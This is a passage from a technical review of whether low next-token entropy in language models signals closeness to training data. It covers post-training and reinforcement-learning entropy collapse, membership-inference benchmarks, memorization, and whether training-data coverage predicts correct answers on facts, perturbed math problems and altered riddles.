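Another of their experiments separates the two explanations better. They gave models a plan followed by a message about what happened next. In one case, a robot is carrying a fragile package through a corridor, and the message is either that the robot has reached the corridor or that a cart is blocking it. Messages that disrupted the plan raised the branching factor, although the effect was close to zero in some heavily post-trained models. A blocked corridor is an ordinary event described in ordinary English, so distance from the training data probably doesn't explain the rise. But it conflicts with the plan and leaves the model with more choices about what to do.

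Yang, Li and Holtzman also tested whether prompts that resembled the training data led to lower branching factors. They scored each prompt by the average log-probability of its least probable 20% of tokens, a common indicator of whether a text was in the training data. Prompts that scored as more familiar had lower branching factors in some models and higher ones in others. This is only weak evidence against treating low entropy as a sign of closeness to the training data, because the indicator is based on the model's probabilities and they applied it to prompts, not outputs.

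### Post-training

Post-training lowers entropy much more than most differences between prompts or models do. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that post-training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and could reduce it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output.

They traced the reduction through the stages of one public training pipeline, using a story-writing task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Two methods of training on preferences between responses then lowered it to about 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, however, preference training had a larger effect than fine-tuning.

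Much of the effect may come from the first few words. When a base model was unsure of the next word, the researchers let a small post-trained model choose it. A few such words early in the output were enough to lower the base model's branching factor. They suggest that post-training steers a model towards predictable kinds of response that the base model could already produce, in which case the low entropy comes partly from pretraining.

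Post-training can lower a model's entropy while making it worse at predicting human-written text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the models' output but raised their log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on human-written text.

### Reinforcement learning and entropy collapse

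Suppose a model being trained with reinforcement learning answers a question with "12" 70% of the time and "15" 30% of the time, so its entropy is 0.88 bits. If "12" earns a reward, training might raise the probability of "12" to 90%, and entropy would fall to 0.47 bits. If "15" earns the reward, entropy would first rise to 1 bit, when the answers are equally likely, and then fall. In both cases the model has seen no new documents, only its own answers and their rewards.

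Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed this loss of entropy in 11 base models that they trained on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. When nothing in the training counteracted the fall, performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

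R = −a exp(H) + b

with constants a and b for each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is essentially the branching factor, performance rose in a straight line as the branching factor fell. It could go no higher than b − a, the value at zero entropy.

They explain the fall with an approximate formula for one training step:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of output a, η is the learning rate, and A(a) is the advantage, which measures how much more reward the output received than expected. The covariance is positive when more probable outputs tend to receive more reward. Training then makes those outputs even more probable, and entropy falls. In the paper's experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easy problems.

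The formula assumes that the model has separate scores for each context, but a language model uses the same weights for all contexts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that this mismatch distorts the estimates of entropy change. Other work still supports the general pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

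*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that whether entropy collapses depends on the diversity of the training data and on settings such as the limit on the size of each update. It also finds that models with more severe collapse are more poorly calibrated. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy grows until training becomes unstable.

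After reinforcement learning, low entropy can mean that an output resembles those that earned rewards. If we count the model's rewarded attempts as training data, low entropy could still indicate closeness to training data, but it would be little evidence of closeness to the documents in the corpus.

These studies measure changes in entropy over the course of training, not the falls within a single output that might be interpreted as closeness to the training data. Training could cause such falls if rewards affect some parts of an output more than others. For example, if every rewarded solution ends with the same phrase, training will make the end of an output especially predictable.

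### When errors accumulate

Entropy can also rise as an output grows longer. Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families on encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs, with outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on human-written text stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, but entropy per token increased when the models wrote their own text.

During training, a model always predicts the next token of existing text, but during generation it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Cao and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a simplified model that generates text normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in training, and then switches to a high-entropy distribution. If the chance of such a token is 1% at each step, 63% of outputs will have switched after 100 tokens. Average entropy rises because the share of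 outputs that have switched keeps growing.

More training data makes derailment less likely, but perhaps only slowly. In the simplified model, if the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token seen only once changes with the number of training tokens m as

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data hardly helps. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The real models showed a similar difference as they grew larger, with the gap between entropy and log loss shrinking with an exponent of about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code.

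This partly supports the closeness reading. When a model continues its own mistakes, the contexts are unlike those in its training data, and its entropy rises. In the simplified model, the trigger is a token with very low corpus coverage.

Entropy can either rise or fall when text drifts away from normal writing. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) compares several continuations of "The cat". Entropy stays within a middle band for normal text, rises above it for gibberish and falls below it for repetition. A fall in entropy may therefore mean that gibberish is giving way to normal text or that normal text is starting to loop, depending on whether the fall begins above the band or within it.

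Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises in base models, while Yang, Li and Holtzman found that it falls, even though both tested Llama 2 and Llama 3. The most likely reason is that they sampled differently. Cao and colleagues sampled without truncation for their main results, which allows the rare tokens that they blame for derailment. A top-p threshold of 0.9 removes most of those tokens. Whether entropy rises or falls can therefore depend on a decoding setting, which has no effect on what the model learned from its training data.

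### Controls

Researchers would need to rule out these other causes, using a different comparison for each, before attributing a fall in entropy to the training data.

| Other cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Copying | Change earlier passages that share wording with the output, and measure entropy again |
| Narrowing | Compare several outputs for the same question at the same stage, including some that lead to wrong answers |
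| Format | Ask for the same content in different formats, and exclude template tokens from the average |
| Post-training | Measure the entropy of the base model on the same text |
| Sampling and accumulated errors | Generate outputs with and without truncation, and calculate entropy over the full vocabulary |

A more direct test would compare two models with the same design and training, except that only one was trained on a particular set of documents. Researchers could give both models the same finished text on the subject of those documents and measure entropy at each token. Using the same text would hold its format and opportunities for copying constant. If entropy fell further in the model trained on the documents, and the difference persisted across several training runs, the documents would be the likely cause.

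## Whether low entropy identifies text the model was trained on

Membership inference means using a model's behavior to determine whether a given text was in its training set. Researchers usually have only the finished model to work with, because they can rarely train a second one without the text for comparison. Membership inference could reveal whether a developer trained on a benchmark's test questions or on copyrighted books. It also tests the strictest version of the claim that low entropy indicates closeness to the training data, because no text is closer to that data than one already in it.

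Low perplexity was an obvious signal to try, since training on a text may raise its probability more than that of similar text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, using training text from an artificial source with a known entropy rate. This rate is the average uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows exactly how the source works, and no model can achieve a lower average loss on new text from the source. Every model in the experiment had a loss far below this limit on its training text, so it must have memorized some of it. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for a news article, so low perplexity may only mean that the article is easy to predict.

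### Scores for detecting membership

Perplexity can serve as a score by itself. The entropy score is the average next-token entropy over the whole text. Min-K%++ uses both token probabilities and entropy. For each token x, it calculates

z = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log-probability under the model's own distribution at that position. It then averages the lowest 20% of these values, and a higher average suggests membership. An older version without the adjustment for μ and σ, Min-K%, is the score that Yang, Li and Holtzman applied to their prompts.

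The mean μ equals Σ p(v) log p(v), which is the negative of the entropy. The numerator is therefore log p(x) + H, so high entropy can raise the Min-K%++ score and make the text look more like training data. Suppose the observed token has a probability of 0.2 in two places. In the first, one other token has the remaining 0.8, so the entropy is 0.72 bits and z is −2. In the second, 80 other tokens share the 0.8 equally, so the entropy is 5.8 bits and z is +2. The first place looks more familiar if judged by its low entropy, but Min-K%++ gives the second a higher score.

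Generated entropy is the average entropy over a response that the model writes when given only the question. It does not use the wording of the response in the training set. This score most closely matches the claim about falling uncertainty, which also concerns text that the model writes.

### The WildTrace results

In *WildTrace* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and Wei tested these scores on models whose training data they controlled. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Post-training used 2.15 million questions with responses for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 pairs of responses for preference optimization, and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. At each stage, they held back 250 examples from each of four tasks (math, coding, instruction following and general question answering) as non-members. They picked 250 members per task from the examples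 that remained in the training set.

Members and non-members therefore came from the same distribution. As a check, Zhang and colleagues trained nine classifiers to separate the two groups from the text alone. The best averaged an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.53. The table gives the AUROC of each membership score, averaged over the four tasks.

| Score | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Overall |
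|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.491 |
| Generated entropy | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.497 |
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.532 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.558 |

Neither entropy score was better than guessing at any stage. With 250 texts in each group, chance typically shifts the AUROC for one task by about 0.03, so small differences from 0.5 mean little. Min-K%++ had the highest overall average of the 13 methods tested. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, it identified 12% of members, while entropy identified 5%, the same as random guessing.

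The overall averages understate how much the fine-tuned model retained. On question answering after supervised fine-tuning, Min-K%++ reached 0.758, while entropy scored 0.444 on the same texts, so members had slightly higher entropy than non-members. For reinforcement learning, scores computed on existing text could use only the question, which the model is not trained to predict at that stage. Non-members were also excluded only from the stage being tested, so the model may have seen some of them in earlier training, which would make the groups harder to tell apart.

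Subtracting the score of the model from before the training stage reveals more, because it removes much of the effect of how predictable a text is. After supervised fine-tuning, this correction raised the average AUROC of Min-K% to about 0.80, so the model had retained traces of which examples it was trained on. The average for Min-K% over all three stages was still only 0.604, and entropy stayed at 0.49 after fine-tuning even with the correction.

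A likely reason is that training raises the probability of the token that occurs, which does not always lower entropy. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 0.1 and another token 0.9, and training raises the first token's probability to 0.4. Its perplexity falls from 10 to 2.5, but the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits.

### Why earlier tests looked better

Many earlier benchmarks used publication dates to decide which texts were members. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023. A detector can separate the two groups using recent names and dates, even if the model retained nothing about individual articles.

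Differences in subject have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 10,000 examples and found that perplexity separated math members from math non-members with an AUROC of 0.718. When they took the non-members from question answering instead, the AUROC rose to 0.968. Perplexity also separated math non-members from question-answering non-members with an AUROC of 0.949, even though the model had trained on neither group.

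Small training sets also make membership easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data but included the same 1,000 members in every training set and kept the other settings fixed.

| Training examples | Perplexity AUROC | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.789 | 0.922 |
| 200,000 | 0.761 | 0.905 |
| 400,000 | 0.662 | 0.598 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.618 | 0.517 |

Entropy was the best of the six scores compared when the model was trained on 10,000 examples, and the worst at a million. The model with 10,000 examples went through its data five times, and the members made up a tenth of that data. A model trained this way can become nearly certain of each next token in a member, which lowers entropy as well as perplexity. Testing only small models of this kind would therefore make entropy look like an excellent sign of membership.

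### Tests on pretraining data

Other carefully matched benchmarks also found weak signals, although their results did not all agree. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts used before a certain step in the training of Pythia models with texts used after it. No method had an AUROC significantly above 0.5 for any model between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results with OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.65. The best method, which adjusts log-perplexity for how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, reached 0.68. The paper does not test the text's average entropy.

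Members and non-members were matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A non-member was rejected if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training corpus. This rule excludes near-copies of training text, but the remaining non-members may overlap less with the corpus than a random unseen text from the same source would. Part of the AUROC may therefore reflect overlap with the corpus rather than membership itself.

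Curated math problems were an exception. With OLMo 3, five scores including perplexity separated GSM8K problems in the training data from unseen ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Repetition does not fully explain this, because GSM8K problems typically occurred six times in OLMo 2's training data and were easy to detect, while training text from general web pages occurred nine times and was much harder to detect.

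The result also doesn't extend to every model trained on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested whether perplexity and entropy could distinguish GSM8K's training problems from its test problems in two Apertus models, whose post-training data included the training problems. Both measures performed close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5), with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51 for perplexity and 0.53 and 0.52 for entropy. Low perplexity on a GSM8K problem can therefore be strong evidence that one model was trained on it but almost no evidence that another was.

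Even if texts the model was trained on (members) have a lower average loss than other texts (non-members), the loss of any one text may be weak evidence of whether it was in the training data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average loss of 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, or perplexities of about 7.1 and 9.2. AUROC was only 0.54, because losses varied so much from text to text that the two groups overlapped almost completely.

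### Membership and broader closeness

The WildTrace result rules out low entropy as a general sign that a text was in the training set, but entropy could still be linked to broader regions of the training data. The unseen math problems in WildTrace came from the same collection as the problems in the training set, so both had about the same number of similar training problems around them. If entropy depends on that number, or on how well the training data covers a subject, seen and unseen problems should have about the same entropy, as they did.

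The two groups differ, however, in their distance to the nearest training example. A member's distance is zero because it is itself a training example, while a non-member's is the distance to its nearest neighbor in the training data. If entropy followed this distance closely, it should have separated the groups at least a little. The result is therefore evidence against treating entropy as a fine measure of distance, even among texts of the same kind.

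Two sets of non-members, math and question answering, differed sharply in perplexity, although the fine-tuning data contained both kinds of text. Evidence for the broader reading is hard to obtain from such comparisons because math solutions may be more predictable regardless of training. Comparing models trained with and without similar problems would show whether training coverage also matters.

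### Text that a model can recite

Low entropy is a much better sign of training text when the model has memorized the text word for word. To test for this, researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that models recalled little of most passages, but the number of passages spiked sharply at complete recall.

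Models usually memorize only a small share of the passages they are trained on. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the share memorized during fine-tuning ranged from 0.015% for web pages to 4.6% for a collection of company emails. Much of the memorized text in emails and conversations was duplicated or templated.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repetition by inserting passages into pretraining data between 0 and 256 times. The number was chosen at random for each passage, so repeated passages were not systematically simpler than the others. The study found that memorization depends on how often a passage occurs relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a model memorizes a password more easily if it appears once in 100 billion tokens than if it appears once in 500 billion. The same dilution could explain why membership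 became harder to detect in WildTrace as the training set grew. However, repetition doesn't always lead to recitation. The models in *Apertus* (2025) did not recite passages that occurred up to 128 times, which its developers attribute to a training loss that skips some tokens.

Entropy tends to be low when a model recites training text, as expected if low entropy indicates closeness to training data. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) averaged entropy at each token over 10,000 sentences. Entropy was lower for memorized sentences, and it rose significantly where a model stopped reproducing the original. *Retracing the Past* (2025) also reports relatively high entropy just before memorized passages begin, so a sharp fall in entropy can mark the point where a model starts to recite.

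But most low-entropy text may not be memorized. Suppose 1% of a model's output is memorized and all of it has low entropy, while 20% of the remaining output also has low entropy. Then less than 5% of the low-entropy output is memorized. Wuhrmann and colleagues' search showed a similar problem with real text, since most high-probability windows had no exact match.

Even word-for-word completion of a document doesn't prove that the model was trained on that wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 sequences that a model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of the sequences. It may have inferred them from a pattern, such as a numbered list, or from near-copies that remained in the training data.

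Some research on memorization measures the entropy of the text itself, meaning how varied its tokens are, rather than the model's predictive entropy. Huang et al., in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, report that across sets of texts, this entropy rises linearly with a memorization score that counts differences between the model's output and the original. A higher score means worse recall, so varied text was harder for models to reproduce.

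*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports what seems to be the opposite result. Models trained repeatedly on random strings memorized low-entropy strings more slowly than high-entropy ones, but they were better at guessing the low-entropy strings before memorizing them. These better guesses may reconcile the two results, because a score based on differences from the original reflects good guesses as well as memory. They are also another reason not to equate confident prediction with memory of a particular text.

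### Copied and new programs

Comparing copied outputs with correct outputs that the model had not copied would show whether its confidence depends on training text or only on being right. In a November 2026 experiment close to this comparison, *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues trained a small model with 22 million parameters to write programs in BF, a language with eight commands. The model received a desired output and had to write a program of up to 18 commands that produced it.

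Ermilova and colleagues analyzed 10,000 cases from their dataset of 433,688 programs and outputs. In 2,328 cases, the model wrote a program identical to one in the training data. In another 1,490 cases, it wrote a different program that also produced the right output. The remaining 6,182 programs were wrong. They compared these groups using a learned confidence score, which uses the model's hidden features to estimate whether a token agrees with a reference answer.

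Scores for the copied programs peaked around 0.135, and this peak was about 1.6 times as high as another near zero. Scores for the new correct programs peaked mainly near zero, where the distribution was about 2.9 times as high as it was around 0.115. The score was therefore usually higher when the model reproduced training text than when it solved the problem another way.

This is limited evidence about entropy because Ermilova and colleagues did not report entropy separately for copied and new programs. Across all 10,000 programs, entropy had a correlation of −0.37 with the learned score, so a linear relationship accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the score. New programs could have had higher entropy than copied ones, or about the same.

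The difference in the learned score may also come partly from how the score was constructed. Ermilova and colleagues counted a token as correct only if it matched the token at the same position in the reference answer. If the references were the programs in the dataset, as seems likely, a new program counted as wrong wherever it departed from them, even if it worked. The score would then have been trained to predict agreement with the dataset, so it would be higher for copies. The scores of incorrect programs also had their main peak near zero, so a low score did little to distinguish a working new program from a broken one.

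## Whether closeness to training data predicts correct answers

Even if low uncertainty showed that an output was close to the training data, the output would be more reliable only if text close to that data tends to be correct. Some researchers have tested this by counting relevant text in a model's training corpus. Others have controlled the training data or slightly changed familiar questions so that the right answer is different.

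### Facts that many documents mention

The best evidence that closeness to training data predicts correct answers comes from questions about facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the main entity in each TriviaQA question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

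This way of counting relevant documents is crude. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Questions about obscure subjects might also be harder for other reasons. But on a second question set, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, although unlike the models, they could consult a source text.

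Kandpal and colleagues got stronger evidence by retraining. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

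Among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with how many documents mentioned the entity or how many mentioned the answer. For example, a model can be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning that he was born there.

The same pattern appears in newer models. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models pretrained entirely on a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. They searched that collection for passages that answer questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and used another language model to discard accidental matches. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with 1 to 5. A version with 561 million parameters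 showed no such increase, but it got fewer than 1% of the questions exactly right.

The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from a 1.9-billion-parameter version.

| Question set | Answer found in the corpus | No answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| SQuAD | 11.4% | 1.5% |

The model almost always failed when the search found no supporting passage, and it still failed about 80% of the time or more when the search found one. In *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of scholarly references from 38 models also rose with topic frequency, though that frequency was measured in a catalog of publications, not in training corpora.

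### Checking an answer without knowing the right one

Counting the training documents that link a question to its correct answer requires knowing that answer. Someone checking a model's output has only the wording of the question and the output, and can count only how often that wording appears in the training data.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether these counts help to detect wrong answers. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and indexed the models' 1.3-trillion-token training corpus, leaving out its books for copyright reasons. The index let them look up how often any sequence of tokens occurs. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require answers from memory, and from CoQA, which provides a passage that usually contains the answer.

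For each question, they averaged the counts of all sequences of a given length, from one to five tokens. For each answer, they did the same with sequences of one and two tokens, and also counted how often the whole answer occurs. They tried a second kind of score as well, which measures how predictable the wording is from the corpus counts:

score = average of log(count of n tokens / count of the first n − 1 of them)

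If a two-token phrase occurs 200 times and its first token occurs 1,000 times, for example, the phrase contributes log 0.2.

None of the counts separated right from wrong answers as well as the average log-probability the model assigned to its own answer. On the two sets without passages, the counts for questions reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, they had no measurable relationship with correctness, probably because the model could read the answer in the passage.

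How often the answer itself occurs in the corpus strongly predicted correctness on CoQA when answers had to match the reference exactly, but much less strongly when they did not. Answer length may explain part of this, because a long answer seldom occurs word for word in a corpus and seldom matches a short reference exactly, even if it is right.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from log-probability, either alone or together with the best counts. The simplest classifier was a single threshold on log-probability. Another was a decision tree of depth three, which applies up to three yes-or-no tests to the scores. The table gives accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

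| Question set | Threshold, log-probability | Tree, log-probability | Tree, with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

On TriviaQA, the counts added very little. A small neural network that used only log-probability reached 0.776, 0.005 below the best result with counts.

The much larger improvement on NQ-Open is measured against the tree that used log-probability alone. That tree did worse than a single threshold, probably because it had fitted noise in its training examples. The gain over the threshold is 0.085. Accuracy also varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.057 for the tree with counts and 0.126 for the threshold. The larger set of features also included the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement.

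The gain on NQ-Open also did not hold for the smaller model. With a more lenient definition of a correct answer, adding the counts raised the tree's accuracy from 0.501 to 0.610 for the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.602 to 0.551 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The results may be weak partly because even simple questions contain new wording. In NQ-Open, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences occur nowhere in the indexed corpus. A question can therefore have low counts because of its phrasing, even if the corpus states the relevant fact many times in other words.

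### Very common answers that are wrong

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues found an S-shaped relationship between how frequent an output's wording was and how likely the output was to be correct. The outputs with the most frequent wording were often wrong, so familiar wording is not a reliable sign of truth. Below a certain frequency, outputs tended to be real names, and in that range more frequent answers were more likely to be correct.

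They attribute the very frequent wrong outputs to memorized or templated text. Their prompts contained a few examples, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. When asked how many episodes are in a season of the series *Nashville*, the model wrote only "Q:", a string that is very common in the corpus and that the model gave a fairly high probability. One branch of a decision tree for NQ-Open picked out 57 wrong outputs, including several of this kind, so some of the improvement on that dataset came from catching a formatting failure that has little to do with gaps in the model's knowledge.

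An S-shaped relationship can also give a useful score a low AUROC. Suppose that ranking 100 right and 100 wrong answers by frequency puts 50 wrong answers first, then all the right ones, then the other 50 wrong ones. A random right answer ranks above a random wrong one exactly half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. But a decision tree can separate the two groups perfectly by using two thresholds to accept only the answers in the middle. This may be why counts with a low AUROC still improved some of the trees.

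### When the corpus favors a wrong answer

A more serious problem arises when people often repeat a wrong answer. Pretraining lowers a model's loss by matching its predictions to the frequencies in the corpus. If 900 documents complete a sentence with a popular myth and 100 complete it with the truth, the loss on that sentence is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding will then produce the myth every time, even if the model is trained on ten times as much text with the same proportions.

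TruthfulQA tests models on misconceptions of this kind, but it has no counts of how often each one occurs in a particular model's corpus. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that repetition was the cause.

A model can make errors even if every statement in its training data is true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a common association overrides a rarer one with similar wording. For example, a model that has seen "Happy New Year" far more often than "Happy Groundhog Day" may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

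To measure this, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens, so they knew exactly how often each association occurred. Some statements shared most of their tokens but had different endings, and one ending was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often a model gave the common ending when the rare one was right, divided by how often it gave the common ending when that was right. This relative error rate R followed

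R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much damage as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate can't grow forever.

Errors also became more frequent when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and when the model was larger. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answer more trivia questions correctly. The two findings can both hold because the studies measure different things, and a larger model could recall more facts overall while confusing closely related ones more often.

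Zhang, Li and colleagues also give an example from GPT-4o. When told that someone puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly answered that the chance of finding it alive was 0%. When a longer prompt listed the contents of the box, again including a dead cat, the model answered 50%, which is the usual answer to the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the experimental result that longer shared wording makes the error more likely.

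However, common associations don't explain most factual errors. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's wrong answers with the correct ones, using Wikipedia in place of the model's unknown training corpus. Wikipedia is a reasonable substitute because Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by their number of relevant documents gave much the same order in Wikipedia as in four larger corpora, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

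Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers, depending on the topic, named something more popular than the right answer. But only 20% to 40% appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. The difference in popularity was clearest for the birthplaces of basketball players, where the wrong answers had a median popularity of 186, measured by links from Wikipedia's different language versions, and the correct answers to the same questions had a median of 75. For film directors, the wrong answers were less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21.

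### Familiar problems with different answers

A question can also be almost identical to one in the training data and have a different answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, and made two versions of each, both with a small edit that changes the answer. The original method of solution still works after the simple edit, which is usually a change of numbers, but fails after the hard edit.

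The two versions are almost equally close to the original by one measure. Huang, Guo and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns texts into points in a feature space, to find which of the 279 originals was closest to each edited version. For both kinds of edit, the closest was nearly always the correct one. Accuracy differed greatly between the two kinds, as the table shows for four of the 18 models.

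| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

The hard edits also require more difficult mathematics, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the models were repeating a memorized method. The researchers therefore inspected 20 errors on problems whose easier versions a model had solved, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization.

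In one case, the original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must have sat next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this type.

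The simple edits provide cleaner evidence about membership because they keep the difficulty about the same. Some of the 279 problems came from MATH's published training set and the others from its test set. MetaMath, a 13-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, solved 32% of the original training-set problems but only 7% after a simple edit. It solved 5% of the original test-set problems and 8% of the edited ones. Being close to the training data apparently helped with the exact problems but not with new versions that needed the same method. o1-mini's accuracy on the training-set problems fell only from 94% to 93%.

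### Altered riddles and newer models

Tests on 2026 models show that the same memory can help with one question and hurt with another. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is possible simply because Monday follows Sunday.

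Nine models answered each riddle ten times, with any extended reasoning switched off. On average, they got 85% of the original riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones. The altered riddles weren't harder in themselves, since 100 people who answered samples of the same riddles got 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered versions right. In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were still a trick.

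To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many riddles five of the models reproduced almost exactly, and how often they solved each of the two versions.

| Model | Riddles reproduced | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
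| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |

A model that could reproduce a riddle more closely was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. If the chance of a correct answer would otherwise be 50%, it rises to 59% for the original and falls to 43% for the altered version.

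But a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always get the altered version wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered versions. Extended reasoning might also help a model detect what had changed, but this experiment could not test that.

Changing the rules of a task has a similar effect. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models worked examples of altered arithmetic and checked whether they followed the new rules. Models often reverted to standard arithmetic. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model began to adapt but still reverted more often than expected by chance, and less capable models reverted more often than it did.

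*GeoLaux* (2025) found little sign of memorized answers. It changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems, and the models' performance did not change significantly. The models almost never gave the answers to the original versions. But a model can only repeat an answer it has learned, and the paper takes this result as evidence that its problems were not in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the models would treat an altered version of a problem they had memorized.

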